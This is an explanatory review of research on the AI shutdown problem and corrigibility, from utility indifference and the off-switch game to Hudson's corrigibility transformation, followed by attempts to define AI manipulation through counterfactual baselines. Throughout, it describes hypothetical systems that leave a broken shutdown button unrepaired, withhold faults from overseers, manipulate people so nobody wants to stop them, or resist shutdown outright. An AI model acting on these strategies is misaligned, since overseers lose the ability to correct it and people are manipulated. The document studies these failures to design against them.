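A payment of exactly 10 removes both motives. This is utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed for an AI whose overseer sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first hint of defection. A fixed payment soon goes wrong, however. If the system wins a lottery and its task is suddenly worth 100, a payment of 10 no longer compensates it for shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the payment for every action a:

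f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

U_N is the utility of the normal task, and U_S is the utility that applies after someone presses the button, which rewards shutting down. The first term gives the system what it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts what it expects to get from U_S.

Now suppose the button is broken and repairing it would lower the system's utility by 0.1. To encourage the repair, the designers set U_S at −1,000 if the system keeps running after a press. With the repair, the system expects 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, the system gets 10 if nobody presses, and after a press it gets −1,000 plus a compensating term of 10 + 1,000, for a total of 10. The compensating term cancels the penalty, so the system leaves the button broken. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little utility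 the repair takes away and however large the penalty is. For example, a system writing the software for a fleet of construction machines would not accept even a slight delay to make them stop when someone pressed the button.

### Conditional expectations and counterfactuals

Utility indifference has another fault, which comes from conditioning on "no press" in its formula. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The system receives the same amount as compensation after a press, so it expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm.

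The formula uses what usually happens when the button is not pressed, but it should use what would have happened in this case if nobody had pressed it. Under abduction, the coin that landed tails would still have landed tails without the press, so the system lost nothing by the press and should receive no refund. The arm is then worth 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this fault, but they expect the problem of the broken button to be harder, because the method depends on the refund.

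*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, that deals with both problems. The system evaluates each action under an intervention that fixes the overseer's instruction. Suppose it gives equal weight to a press and to no press, whatever the real chances are. Repairing the button is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 4.9, while leaving it broken is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, so the system repairs it. The system also gains nothing by influencing the overseer, because doing so doesn't change the weights.

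But the fixed weights also remove any reason to keep her informed. Suppose the system discovers a fault in itself that would make her press the button, and reporting it lowers its utility by 0.1. The report can only change whether she presses, which the calculation treats as fixed, so the system doesn't report the fault.

### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the system an incentive to account for what pressing the off switch would reveal about the overseer's wants. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a system tries to maximise the overseer's utility but does not know exactly what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for her to allow it or stop it.

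Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her if she likes it and −10 if she does not, and the system assigns a 60% probability to her liking it. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she allows the plan only when she likes it, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system leaves her in control because her decision uses information it lacks.

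This depends on how reliable she is and how uncertain the system is. Suppose she judges correctly 90% of the time. At 60% confidence, waiting is worth 5 and the system still waits. At 95% confidence, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth only 8.5, so the system acts. In this example, it acts without her whenever its confidence is greater than her reliability. Carey and Everitt point out that a system with inaccurate starting beliefs may ignore instructions, so correction can fail when the system is badly wrong.

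Uncertainty also doesn't help if the designers have misdescribed what the system should be uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that tries to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

When a system and its overseer each see only part of the situation, giving the overseer more information can make the system less willing to defer to her, because she can infer something from its decision to defer. Nayebi (2025) cites this result, by Garber and colleagues, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

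### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define control by how the system and its overseer behave together, without assuming anything about the system's goals. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after she does. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

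- **Obedience.** If the overseer requests shutdown, the system and anything it has created shut down: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown.
- **Vigilance.** The system ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing is worse for her than stopping.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would not leave her with negative expected utility.

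The do-operator in the first condition matters because it makes the condition cover occasions when she would not have asked. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form, which requires only that the system never keep running after an actual request. A chatbot that talked everyone out of asking would satisfy the weaker form without ever shutting down.

Obedience is an interventional condition, but if the system shuts down on request with a probability of exactly 1, there is also a counterfactual guarantee that it would have shut down in each particular case if asked. A probability of 0.99 gives no such guarantee. People do not request shutdown at random, so the 1% of failures could include the cases in which they have reason to ask.

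Vigilance is needed because causal indifference allows a system to withhold important information, and an overseer who lacks that information may not ask it to stop when she should. Caution is needed because a system could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster, leaving even a well-informed overseer with no reason to ask. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions gives its overseer at least zero expected utility, which they treat as neutral.

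The conditions still permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant overseer has no need to stop it. The conditions also require constant supervision, so Carey and Everitt consider an alternative, shutdown alignment, which requires the system to shut down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. One version of the chatbot is shutdown aligned even though the user does not control it. It manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she says, but it still stops at the right times because it can work out what she values.

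### Goals the overseer might have had

Carey and Everitt also analyse non-obstruction, in which the counterfactual varies the overseer's goals rather than the request. A system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for each goal in the set, an overseer who had that goal could achieve it at least as well with the system on as with it off.

Suppose a woman owns an empty shop and could turn it into a bakery or a bookshop by herself. A system that builds a bakery regardless of her wishes helps her if she wants a bakery, but would obstruct her if she wanted a bookshop. A system that builds whichever she chooses obstructs neither goal. Designers can't be sure they have specified people's goals correctly, so they have reason to want good results across many goals people might have. On this reading, corrigibility is valuable as a form of counterfactual alignment, because people who can correct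 a system can steer it towards whatever they actually want.

A system can have one of these properties without the other. A system that hides and uses no resources obstructs nobody, although nobody can correct it. A system that never resists correction may still act too fast for anyone to correct it in time. Non-obstruction also has the same baseline problem as definitions of harm. If a second system would have caused a catastrophe anyway, a system that causes the same catastrophe first counts as non-obstructive, because it leaves people no worse off than if it had stayed off.

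### Separate terms in strict order

Nayebi's design does not try to balance shutdown against the task. It gives the system five separate utility terms, with weights that make the safety terms outweigh the task:

1. deference, which rewards waiting for approval and penalises both acting without it and switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch accessible;
3. truthfulness;
4. low impact, using a version of attainable utility preservation;
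5. the task itself.

For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the system acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 86 points. It can gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points from truthfulness, low impact and the task, so it always waits.

Corrigibility is easier to observe when the system asks the overseer before every action, because she no longer has to wonder whether it would have stopped if she had objected. But someone has to answer each time. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system can be harmful and that a beneficial system can be incorrigible.

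As written, the second term can't detect a broken switch. Nayebi counts the switch as working if an off command leads to a shutdown state, but defines the shutdown states to include every state that follows an off command, so the switch works by definition. An independent test of whether the system had stopped would fix this. But because the term penalises any change in the switch's chance of working, it would then discourage repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one.

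The baseline for the low-impact term is an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is. In the conveyor-belt example, the sushi reaches the customer if the agent does nothing, but the baseline action would freeze the belt. This baseline suits Nayebi's one-step game better than it suits a world that changes by itself.

For longer interactions, Nayebi requires every new system to inherit the same five terms, and shows that small errors in learning them lead to a bounded chance of failure. But if an attacker can alter a system, no program can decide in every case whether the system will ever violate the conditions. Checking is feasible only over a limited number of steps.

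### The Corrigibility Transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. An update is any change to the system's goal, including shutdown, made through a designated channel. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if updates were guaranteed not to change the goal. A system with a corrigible goal therefore has no reason to resist updates in advance.

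The transformation has four steps. First, the system's reward for each action becomes its own prediction of all the reward that would follow under the original goal. It maximises only this immediate reward, so it has no further stake in keeping its goal. Second, the designers let it refuse updates at no cost, which makes any costlier method of preventing them pointless. Third, they reward each action at the value it would have if the system refused updates, whether or not it does refuse. Finally, they add a small bonus, δ, for accepting. The new reward is:

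R(s, a) = Q(s, a while refusing updates) + δ if the system accepts them

Q is the predicted total reward under the original goal, starting from situation s. The table applies this to the button example, with δ = 1.

| Action | Original value | Transformed value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
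| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The system now leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. It also has no reason to provoke a press, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not it receives one.

Predicting what would happen if the system refused an update is an interventional question and needs no abduction, because refusing is something the system could do now. A system can learn to make this prediction by sometimes refusing updates during training. When no update arrives, a policy of accepting updates and a policy of refusing them have the same results, so experience with one also helps predict the results of the other.

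Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile shut it down with a probability of 90%. One tile was a designated channel, whose signals most of the agents could refuse, and the other was not. A separate button disabled each tile. The agent was supposed to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the other. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, the results were:

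| Agent | Accepted designated shutdown | Reached the goal | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6% | 88% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 86% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 86% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 48% | 63% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 11% | 3% |

Since the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every signal. When agents could not refuse, most learned to disable the channel, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

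The large-reward agents are a less convincing comparison. They could earn 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, yet they accepted just 9% of the time, so they had evidently not learned to maximise their own reward. All the agents started with practice runs that refused shutdown, and the transformed agents' immediate bonus may have been easier to learn from. The experiment shows that the method can work in training, but not how the alternatives would behave if they were well trained.

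In the second grid world, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that avoided unripe fruit. The agent was supposed to pick fruit without regard to supervision and accept any update that followed. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted 98% of updates, agents with a large reward for updating accepted 96%, and ordinary agents accepted 5%. Where fruit was scarce, transformed agents accepted 95% and large-reward agents 74%. The large-reward agents also tended to ignore ripe fruit next to them and look for supervised fruit that would get them updated. Agents that could not refuse updates picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits per run, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. A third experiment applied the method to language models through their prompts.

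Hudson's guarantees hold only if the original goal doesn't include its own survival and people don't react differently to a system because of its goal. They don't rule out blocking updates when the system loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to attach at least a small penalty to interference. A system can also block updates as a side effect, or do serious damage before anyone sends one. Passing corrigibility on to new systems requires an extension that penalises creating incorrigible ones, and Hudson assumes that designers already know which actions create them.

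The broken button also remains a problem. If the system will be rewarded as though it refused shutdown either way, it gets 9.9 if it repairs the button and 10 if it doesn't. For the same reason, it would not give up 0.1 to tell the overseer about a fault. Hudson suggests putting vigilance and caution into the original goal, which means the designers must define them.

### Restating the problem

These proposals mostly accept the requirements that Soares and colleagues set out. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues for changing them. First, the requirements should apply to specified circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the situation. For arguments about human extinction, Thorstad says, these are circumstances in which the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Second, the requirements should cover any request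 to shut down, not just a button press. Third, they should not forbid a system from causing its own shutdown, since a system about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

Thorstad also distinguishes what a system prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk, yet drop it when told to. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes what the agent should expect. Suppose a plan is normally worth 10 but has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, so its expected value is about 9. If an urgent request to stop raises the chance of catastrophe to 5%, the expected value falls to −40.5, and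 the agent should shut down.

This works if the agent treats the request as evidence and cares about the catastrophe. These are much the same as the assumptions in the off-switch game. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts disaster should have to show that advanced systems will lack these qualities. That is fair to ask of a forecaster, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to show that the system will have them.

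The restatement also affects what designers should be willing to give up. One of Thornley's proposals is to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no motive to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that such agents choose the length of a run at random even when a longer one would let them achieve far more. If agents are less likely to resist shutdown in dangerous circumstances than the usual arguments suggest, preventing that resistance may not justify the loss in what they achieve.

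Dropping the rule against causing shutdown is riskier than Thorstad's example suggests. It allows a system to warn people about a danger, but also to damage things until somebody presses the shutdown button. These behaviors differ in how they cause the button to be pressed.

### Which presses count

A definition of corrigibility therefore has to say which hypothetical requests it covers. If it covers all of them, the system must obey an intruder, or stop a crane while it holds a load over a street. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system that has begun a building should halt its machinery at once, or keep running for days to take the structure down safely. Thorstad's circumstances and Hudson's designated channels both narrow the range of requests, but someone has to specify that range in advance. If the system judges for itself whether a request qualifies, people lose control whenever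 its judgement is wrong.

The definition also has to specify where the overseer's wishes come from. *Stop button*, an online proposal for a causal solution, has the system treat her wish to press as if it came from outside the world, so that nothing the system does can affect it. This removes the motive to manipulate her. A critic quoted in the discussion of *Stop button* imagines the system preparing to kill everyone. People see this and want to shut it down, but the definition doesn't cover their wish because the system's own behaviour caused it, so the system locks the doors and continues. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a follow-up by the same author, defends the approach for the stop button itself but concedes that a related argument is a strong challenge to using it more widely.

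If the definition does count wishes that the system has caused, it must address systems that keep people from wanting to press at all. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a goal of promoting human welfare may not prevent this when only a few people can stop the system. If 1,000 people out of 8 billion hold that power, and the goal weights everyone's welfare equally, then destroying all the welfare of those 1,000 would reduce the total by one eight-millionth. Keeping them contented and misinformed might reduce it even less. The argument applies only to systems that regard their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected, and it is unclear how many real systems would be like that.

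In Clark's scenario, the button works and the system would obey if anyone pressed it, but the system has arranged for no one to want to press it. An overseer who doesn't press the button because the system deceived her behaves the same as one who doesn't press it because the system truthfully reported that all is well. The system influenced both overseers, so a definition of corrigibility has to specify which kinds of influence are legitimate.

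## Can manipulation be defined by what a person would otherwise have wanted?

Suppose an AI health adviser tells Dana, a smoker, that her latest scan shows early lung damage. The statement is true, it upsets her, and she no longer wants to smoke. Most people would call this good advice. Now suppose the adviser made the damage up, or quoted the one frightening line in a mostly reassuring report because a clinic pays the adviser for each new patient. Dana might stop wanting to smoke in these cases too, but most people would say the adviser had manipulated her. A definition of manipulation has to separate the honest adviser from the lying one and the paid one, even when all three change what she wants.

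One approach is to look at how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly, whereas persuasion can offer reasons that a person consciously weighs. The scan result is a reason, but the shock of hearing it also influences the person. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking give people no new information, yet do not clearly seem manipulative. But true statements can manipulate, for example when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes.

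Carroll, Chan and colleagues identify four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and harm. For harm, they use the same comparison as Richens and colleagues, so they need a baseline for what a person wants. The simplest baseline is what the person wanted at the start, but people also change without being manipulated, and a news service changes its readers' beliefs by keeping them informed.

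### If the adviser had said nothing

Max Harms, a corrigibility researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested another baseline in 2024, namely what the person would value if the system did nothing. Harms scores a system's policy by multiplying two quantities. The first is how much the policy increases the person's power to get what she values. The second is how similar her probable values under the policy are to her probable values if the system did nothing, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. Harms gives the example of e^(−D) as a similarity measure, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

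Suppose Dana has an 80% chance of ranking the pleasure of smoking above her long-term health if the adviser stays silent, and a 30% chance if it speaks. D is then about 0.58 and the similarity about 0.56. To get the same score as an adviser that left her values alone, this one would have to increase her power about 1.8 times as much.

This measure penalises an adviser that spends a year wearing down Dana's concern for her health to make her easier to please. But Harms concedes that it also penalises harmless discussion. A conversation about the history of philosophy might change someone's values in ways she would welcome, but it would still lower the similarity term. Harms offered the measure as a stopgap, and has since disowned the full formula because of an error in the part that measures power.

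The baseline also includes everything else that would have influenced Dana. If tobacco advertising would have made her value smoking more while the adviser was inactive, helping her resist the advertising moves her away from the baseline. Over longer periods, people with an inactive AI would probably replace it, and if the replacement would have brainwashed them, the first system has a reason to produce the same brainwashed values. Harms suggests comparing values over a single moment of inaction. This removes most of these effects, but a change spread over many small steps would barely register at any one step.

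Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the baseline should cover only a person's terminal values, meaning what they want for its own sake, and not their plans. Harms gave the example of learning that an accident had closed the road home and taking a detour, which changed the plan but not the wish to get home. By this standard, a system may tell someone facts that change their plans, but it should not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs and so change how much they care about pigs.

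On this reading, the honest adviser did nothing wrong if Dana had always valued her health and simply thought her lungs were fine. But if the fright left her caring more about a long life and less about enjoying herself, what the adviser said changed her values. Dana herself may not know which happened. Byrnes accepted that the objection might have been overstated, but knew of no way to build such an abstract distinction into an AI whose motivations work somewhat like a human brain's.

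### How she would have changed without a recommender

For recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see, researchers can try to estimate a baseline from data. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model predicts how users' preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. The researchers compare these predicted changes with "natural preference shifts", which would ideally be the changes in a user who could see and digest all the available content herself. No such users exist, so they use a recommender that shows random items as a substitute for having no recommender.

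The distance is how much a user values the items she picks under the real recommender, given her current preferences, minus how much she would have valued them with the preferences she would have developed naturally. Suppose Dana's feed has made her fond of cigarette nostalgia. If she would not have enjoyed it after seeing random items instead, the distance is large.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three engagement scores, judged respectively by users' current, initial and natural preferences.

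| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Its recommendations were on balance worse than nothing when judged by the tastes users would otherwise have had. The penalty reversed this and reduced engagement by about 30%. But a system would be expected to improve on the scores it was trained to maximise, so the result shows that the training worked and gives little evidence about whether the scores capture manipulation. The result also comes from a simulation in which manipulation increased engagement.

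The honest adviser scores badly on this test because a random feed would almost never have shown Dana her own scan, so her change of mind is far from the natural one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues admit that their method will penalise some safe systems. A random feed isn't neutral either, since in their simulation it also shifted users' tastes, though in a different direction from the other recommenders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what the absence of a recommender should mean: random items, the newest items first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. They also ask what follows if users would naturally have become more polarised. For example, a feed that leads Dana to smoke two packs a day passes the test if she would have ended up smoking that much anyway.

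### What Dana would say if she knew

Under another family of definitions, a system manipulates a person if she would object on learning how it had influenced her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and does not agree has been coerced. Dana would have little to object to if she learned that the honest adviser mentioned the damage because it was real and mattered to her health, but she would probably be angry if she learned about the clinic's payments. Her reactions would distinguish the two advisers even if both had exactly the same effect on her values, in which case comparing those values could not.

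Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a similar test. The constitution rules out exploiting people's psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This counterfactual concerns the system's reaction to disclosure, not the person's, so the system can use it during a conversation. But a system convinced that it was acting for Dana's good might be comfortable disclosing methods that she would resent.

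Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention asking users whether they approve of a change once it has happened. This works badly when the influence has also changed how they judge it. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would, by definition, be very happy to have been brainwashed. Similarly, if an adviser conditioned Dana to love smoking, she could thank it afterwards.

The obvious fix is to ask her beforehand, but this has two problems. In the discussion below Byrnes's post, one commenter argues that people can consent to having their minds changed, as they do in therapy or life coaching. Another replies that quite a few people who agree to these later feel that the practitioner manipulated them. Their consent covered only what they expected the practitioner to do. The second problem arises when the question is about a single fact, because an adviser that asks Dana whether she wants to hear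 bad news about her lungs has more or less told her the news.

A third commenter would replace "manipulation" with "legitimacy", borrowing the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that we should normally defer to our own future opinions. We make exceptions for opinions we would form while drunk or after someone had systematically misled us. On this view, a change in Dana's wants is legitimate if she would now trust the process that produces it. Many people refuse heroin because they distrust the way it would change their wants, although they know they would enjoy it and want more. The commenter concedes that what makes a process legitimate is probably as complicated as human values.

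The comments also describe a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, that avoids relying on whichever Dana the adviser creates. It considers the future Dana that each of the adviser's possible actions would produce. All of these Danas can ask an honest AI what happened in the other futures, and the adviser may act only if they approve on the whole. If one action out of ten would condition her to love smoking, the conditioned Dana is outvoted nine to one. But if six of the ten would condition her, each in a different way, the conditioned Danas win unless the procedure discounts them. The result therefore depends on how somebody weights the possible actions and decides which future selves count.

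A more ambitious version replaces Dana's actual opinion with the one she would reach if she could reflect ideally, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Influence counts as counsel if it moves her towards that opinion and as manipulation if it moves her away. The honest adviser passes even if Dana is furious at first. But if she would decide to quit after ideal reflection, the lying adviser passes too, because the definition depends only on what she concludes, not on how she was persuaded. Byrnes also doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result.

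### Whether her wants were the means

All of these tests compare versions of Dana. The alternative is to vary the link between the adviser's words and her wants, and ask whether the adviser would still have chosen the same words. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins with "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, such as a person's political beliefs. A system has an incentive to control such a state when it can raise its reward by changing that state.

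Their remedy keeps the system's reward but changes how it is calculated. The delicate state takes the value it would have had under a default action, while everything else responds to the real action:

path-specific value of a = U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, a is the action under consideration, and Z_ā is the delicate state that the default action ā would have produced. Richens and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to define path-specific harm.

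Suppose the adviser earns 10 if Dana quits and loses 1 for any difficult conversation. Its default is to say nothing, and what it says affects whether she quits only by changing what she wants.

| Action | Chance that she quits | Ordinary value | Path-specific value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Report the damage truthfully | 40% | 3 | 0 |
| Exaggerate the damage | 60% | 5 | 0 |

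Under the ordinary objective, the adviser exaggerates. Under the path-specific objective, it gains nothing by changing her mind, so it neither exaggerates nor tells her the truth. If the designers add a reward of 2 for reporting scan results accurately, the adviser reports them accurately. It would do so regardless of how the news affected her, so her wants are not the means to its reward.

This condemns the paid adviser, who chose the frightening line for its effect, but also a doctor who tells a patient the truth because he hopes she will quit smoking. Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly object that software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. Byrnes adds that an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it, and that beliefs and desires are hard to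 separate. One commenter suggests a compromise in which the AI aims for people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. That fits the honest adviser well, since it could check that Dana had understood her scan and let her decide whether to keep smoking.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, comes closest to this approach. Its 2025 versions forbid the assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda, and count selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. The implied counterfactual is what the assistant would have said if it had no stake in the user's conclusion. This standard covers manipulation through true statements, which a rule against lying would not.

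In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. A path-specific agent takes the long path, but if it has knocked the person into the river by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, the adviser would not create a weakness in Dana in order to use it, but nothing in the objective would stop it from exploiting one that already existed.

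Removing a system's incentive to influence users does not remove its influence. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that the method is safe only when the delicate state, here users' preferences, is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. If the content that interests a user most also radicalises her, a system with no incentive to radicalise her will still do so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a language model can likewise manipulate people by imitating manipulative text from the internet, whether or not it has an incentive to.

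The calculation is also difficult in practice because it combines the real action with beliefs that a different action would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify such quantities without further assumptions. Designers can still remove the incentive with a rough estimate, such as one that freezes the person's preferences at their starting point. Outsiders have an easier way to test whether an existing system chooses its words for their effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest changing how the system's actions affect people and seeing whether it adapts to keep its influence.

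### An intuition about free will

Byrnes reviews most of these approaches, finds that none solves the problem, and offers an explanation. We ordinarily picture a person's will as the uncaused starting point of her actions. In this picture, someone manipulates her when her action traces back to his will instead of hers. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the press to Bob.

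Nothing in a brain matches this picture. Dana's wish to smoke has causes, such as nicotine and the company she keeps, and so does her wish to stop. On Byrnes's account, we see free will in behaviour that seems inherently unpredictable to us, so the better an observer can model Dana, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision was really hers. Empowerment and corrigibility depend on the same picture, because both mean roughly that events follow from the overseer's will rather than someone else's. Whether we call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether we like it.

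People manage well enough with this confused idea, but Byrnes expects that a very capable AI would not. It might keep the idea but stop using it to plan. The moon seems to follow us when we travel at night, but people with that impression can still calculate lunar trajectories at NASA, because the calculations do not use it. Likewise, a system working out how to influence Dana would use its accurate model of her, which has no category for manipulation. Or the system might apply the idea leniently to its own actions, as people do. Those who become good at influencing others mostly go on to do it, and call it inspiration or leadership. An AI that sincerely wanted to avoid manipulating people but also had some other goal might gradually shift a society's norms towards that goal and regard each step as helpful advice.

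Byrnes calls the conclusion a current guess, restricts it to brain-like AI and declines to comment on language models. The conclusion also combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. Even if manipulation has no clean definition, a capable system might still keep the concept and act on it, as people do with "fair" or "rude".

Several commenters think that Byrnes relies too heavily on free will. One defines a central kind of manipulation without it, in which A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H wrong beliefs, and H then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A. This definition covers the lying adviser and the paid one, and probably most manipulation that people complain about. It does not cover an adviser that changes what Dana values using only complete and accurate facts, the case that worries both Byrnes and Harms.

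John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who popularised the phrase "True Name" for the kind of exact definition Byrnes is looking for, argues that such a definition probably exists. General intelligence seems to work by breaking problems into subproblems and handing them to copies of the same problem-solving process. A part working on one subproblem could often do better by overwriting the other parts' goals and recruiting them. A mind whose parts did this all the time could not solve anything complicated, so a generally intelligent mind must have some method of keeping its parts from manipulating one another. Different minds may well converge on the same method. Wentworth admits that nothing in the argument indicates what this method is.

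Byrnes replied that human minds do not contain such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out will not shrink it in the dryer, because she keeps in mind that she wants to look nice. A commenter answered that people quite often lose sight of their larger aims. Another thought that the puzzle remains even if the mind does one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food will set a reminder, but she will not consider making herself vomit so that she is hungrier and buys more. Something keeps her present self from treating her future self as an object to manipulate.

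Even if Wentworth is right, the solution may not carry over to people. The parts of one mind serve a goal that is already settled, so it is clear what would undermine that goal. Byrnes makes this point against a different proposal, that an AI could learn what manipulation is from its own interest in avoiding it. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will resist any change to that goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. People are still working out what they want, and when they object to manipulation, they are objecting to certain ways of working that out.

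Other commenters would accept a less exact standard. A user could instruct an obedient AI not to manipulate her, as she defines it, and to report doubtful cases for her to decide. One commenter imagines an AI that is fond of pink ponies and openly tells the user it will keep emphasising how wonderful they are, which leaves her free to forbid it. The objection was that an AI pursuing ponies would optimise against her judgement as well as her behaviour. It could ensure that she never asked the awkward question, or that the truthful answer sounded harmless. She would approve of each step, even though she would have called the whole sequence severe manipulation if someone had described it to her at the start.

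## What does it mean to do what the overseer would have wanted?

An overseer who approves of each step may still reject the whole sequence, so an instruction to do what she would have wanted does not specify which reaction the system should follow. The phrase has at least four readings, which can require four different actions.

Suppose an AI runs the machinery on Ruth's farm. At midnight, while she is asleep, the AI has to decide what to do about the aphids in her wheat field.

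| Reading | Ruth's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What she would say if asked now | Spray tonight | She saw aphids yesterday |
| What she would say if shown all the facts | Leave the field alone | Ladybirds are already eating the aphids, and the spray would kill them |
| What she would approve after long thought | Turn the field into a meadow | She would realise that she grows wheat only because her father did |
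| What an idealised Ruth would want | Plant forty crops in rotation | She would know everything about soil and never get tired |

The AI could check the first answer by waking Ruth, and the second by waking her and showing her the insect counts. Checking the third would take months of her time. Nobody can check the last one, because the idealised Ruth does not exist. Each later reading corrects mistakes that the one before it leaves in place, but its answer is harder for Ruth to confirm.

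### Decisions and volitions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, but his "volition" is B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. The Fred who knows is so similar to the real one that we say Fred wants box B without noticing that we have imagined a different Fred.

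Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had developed further together. He included the last condition because people form their views in each other's company.

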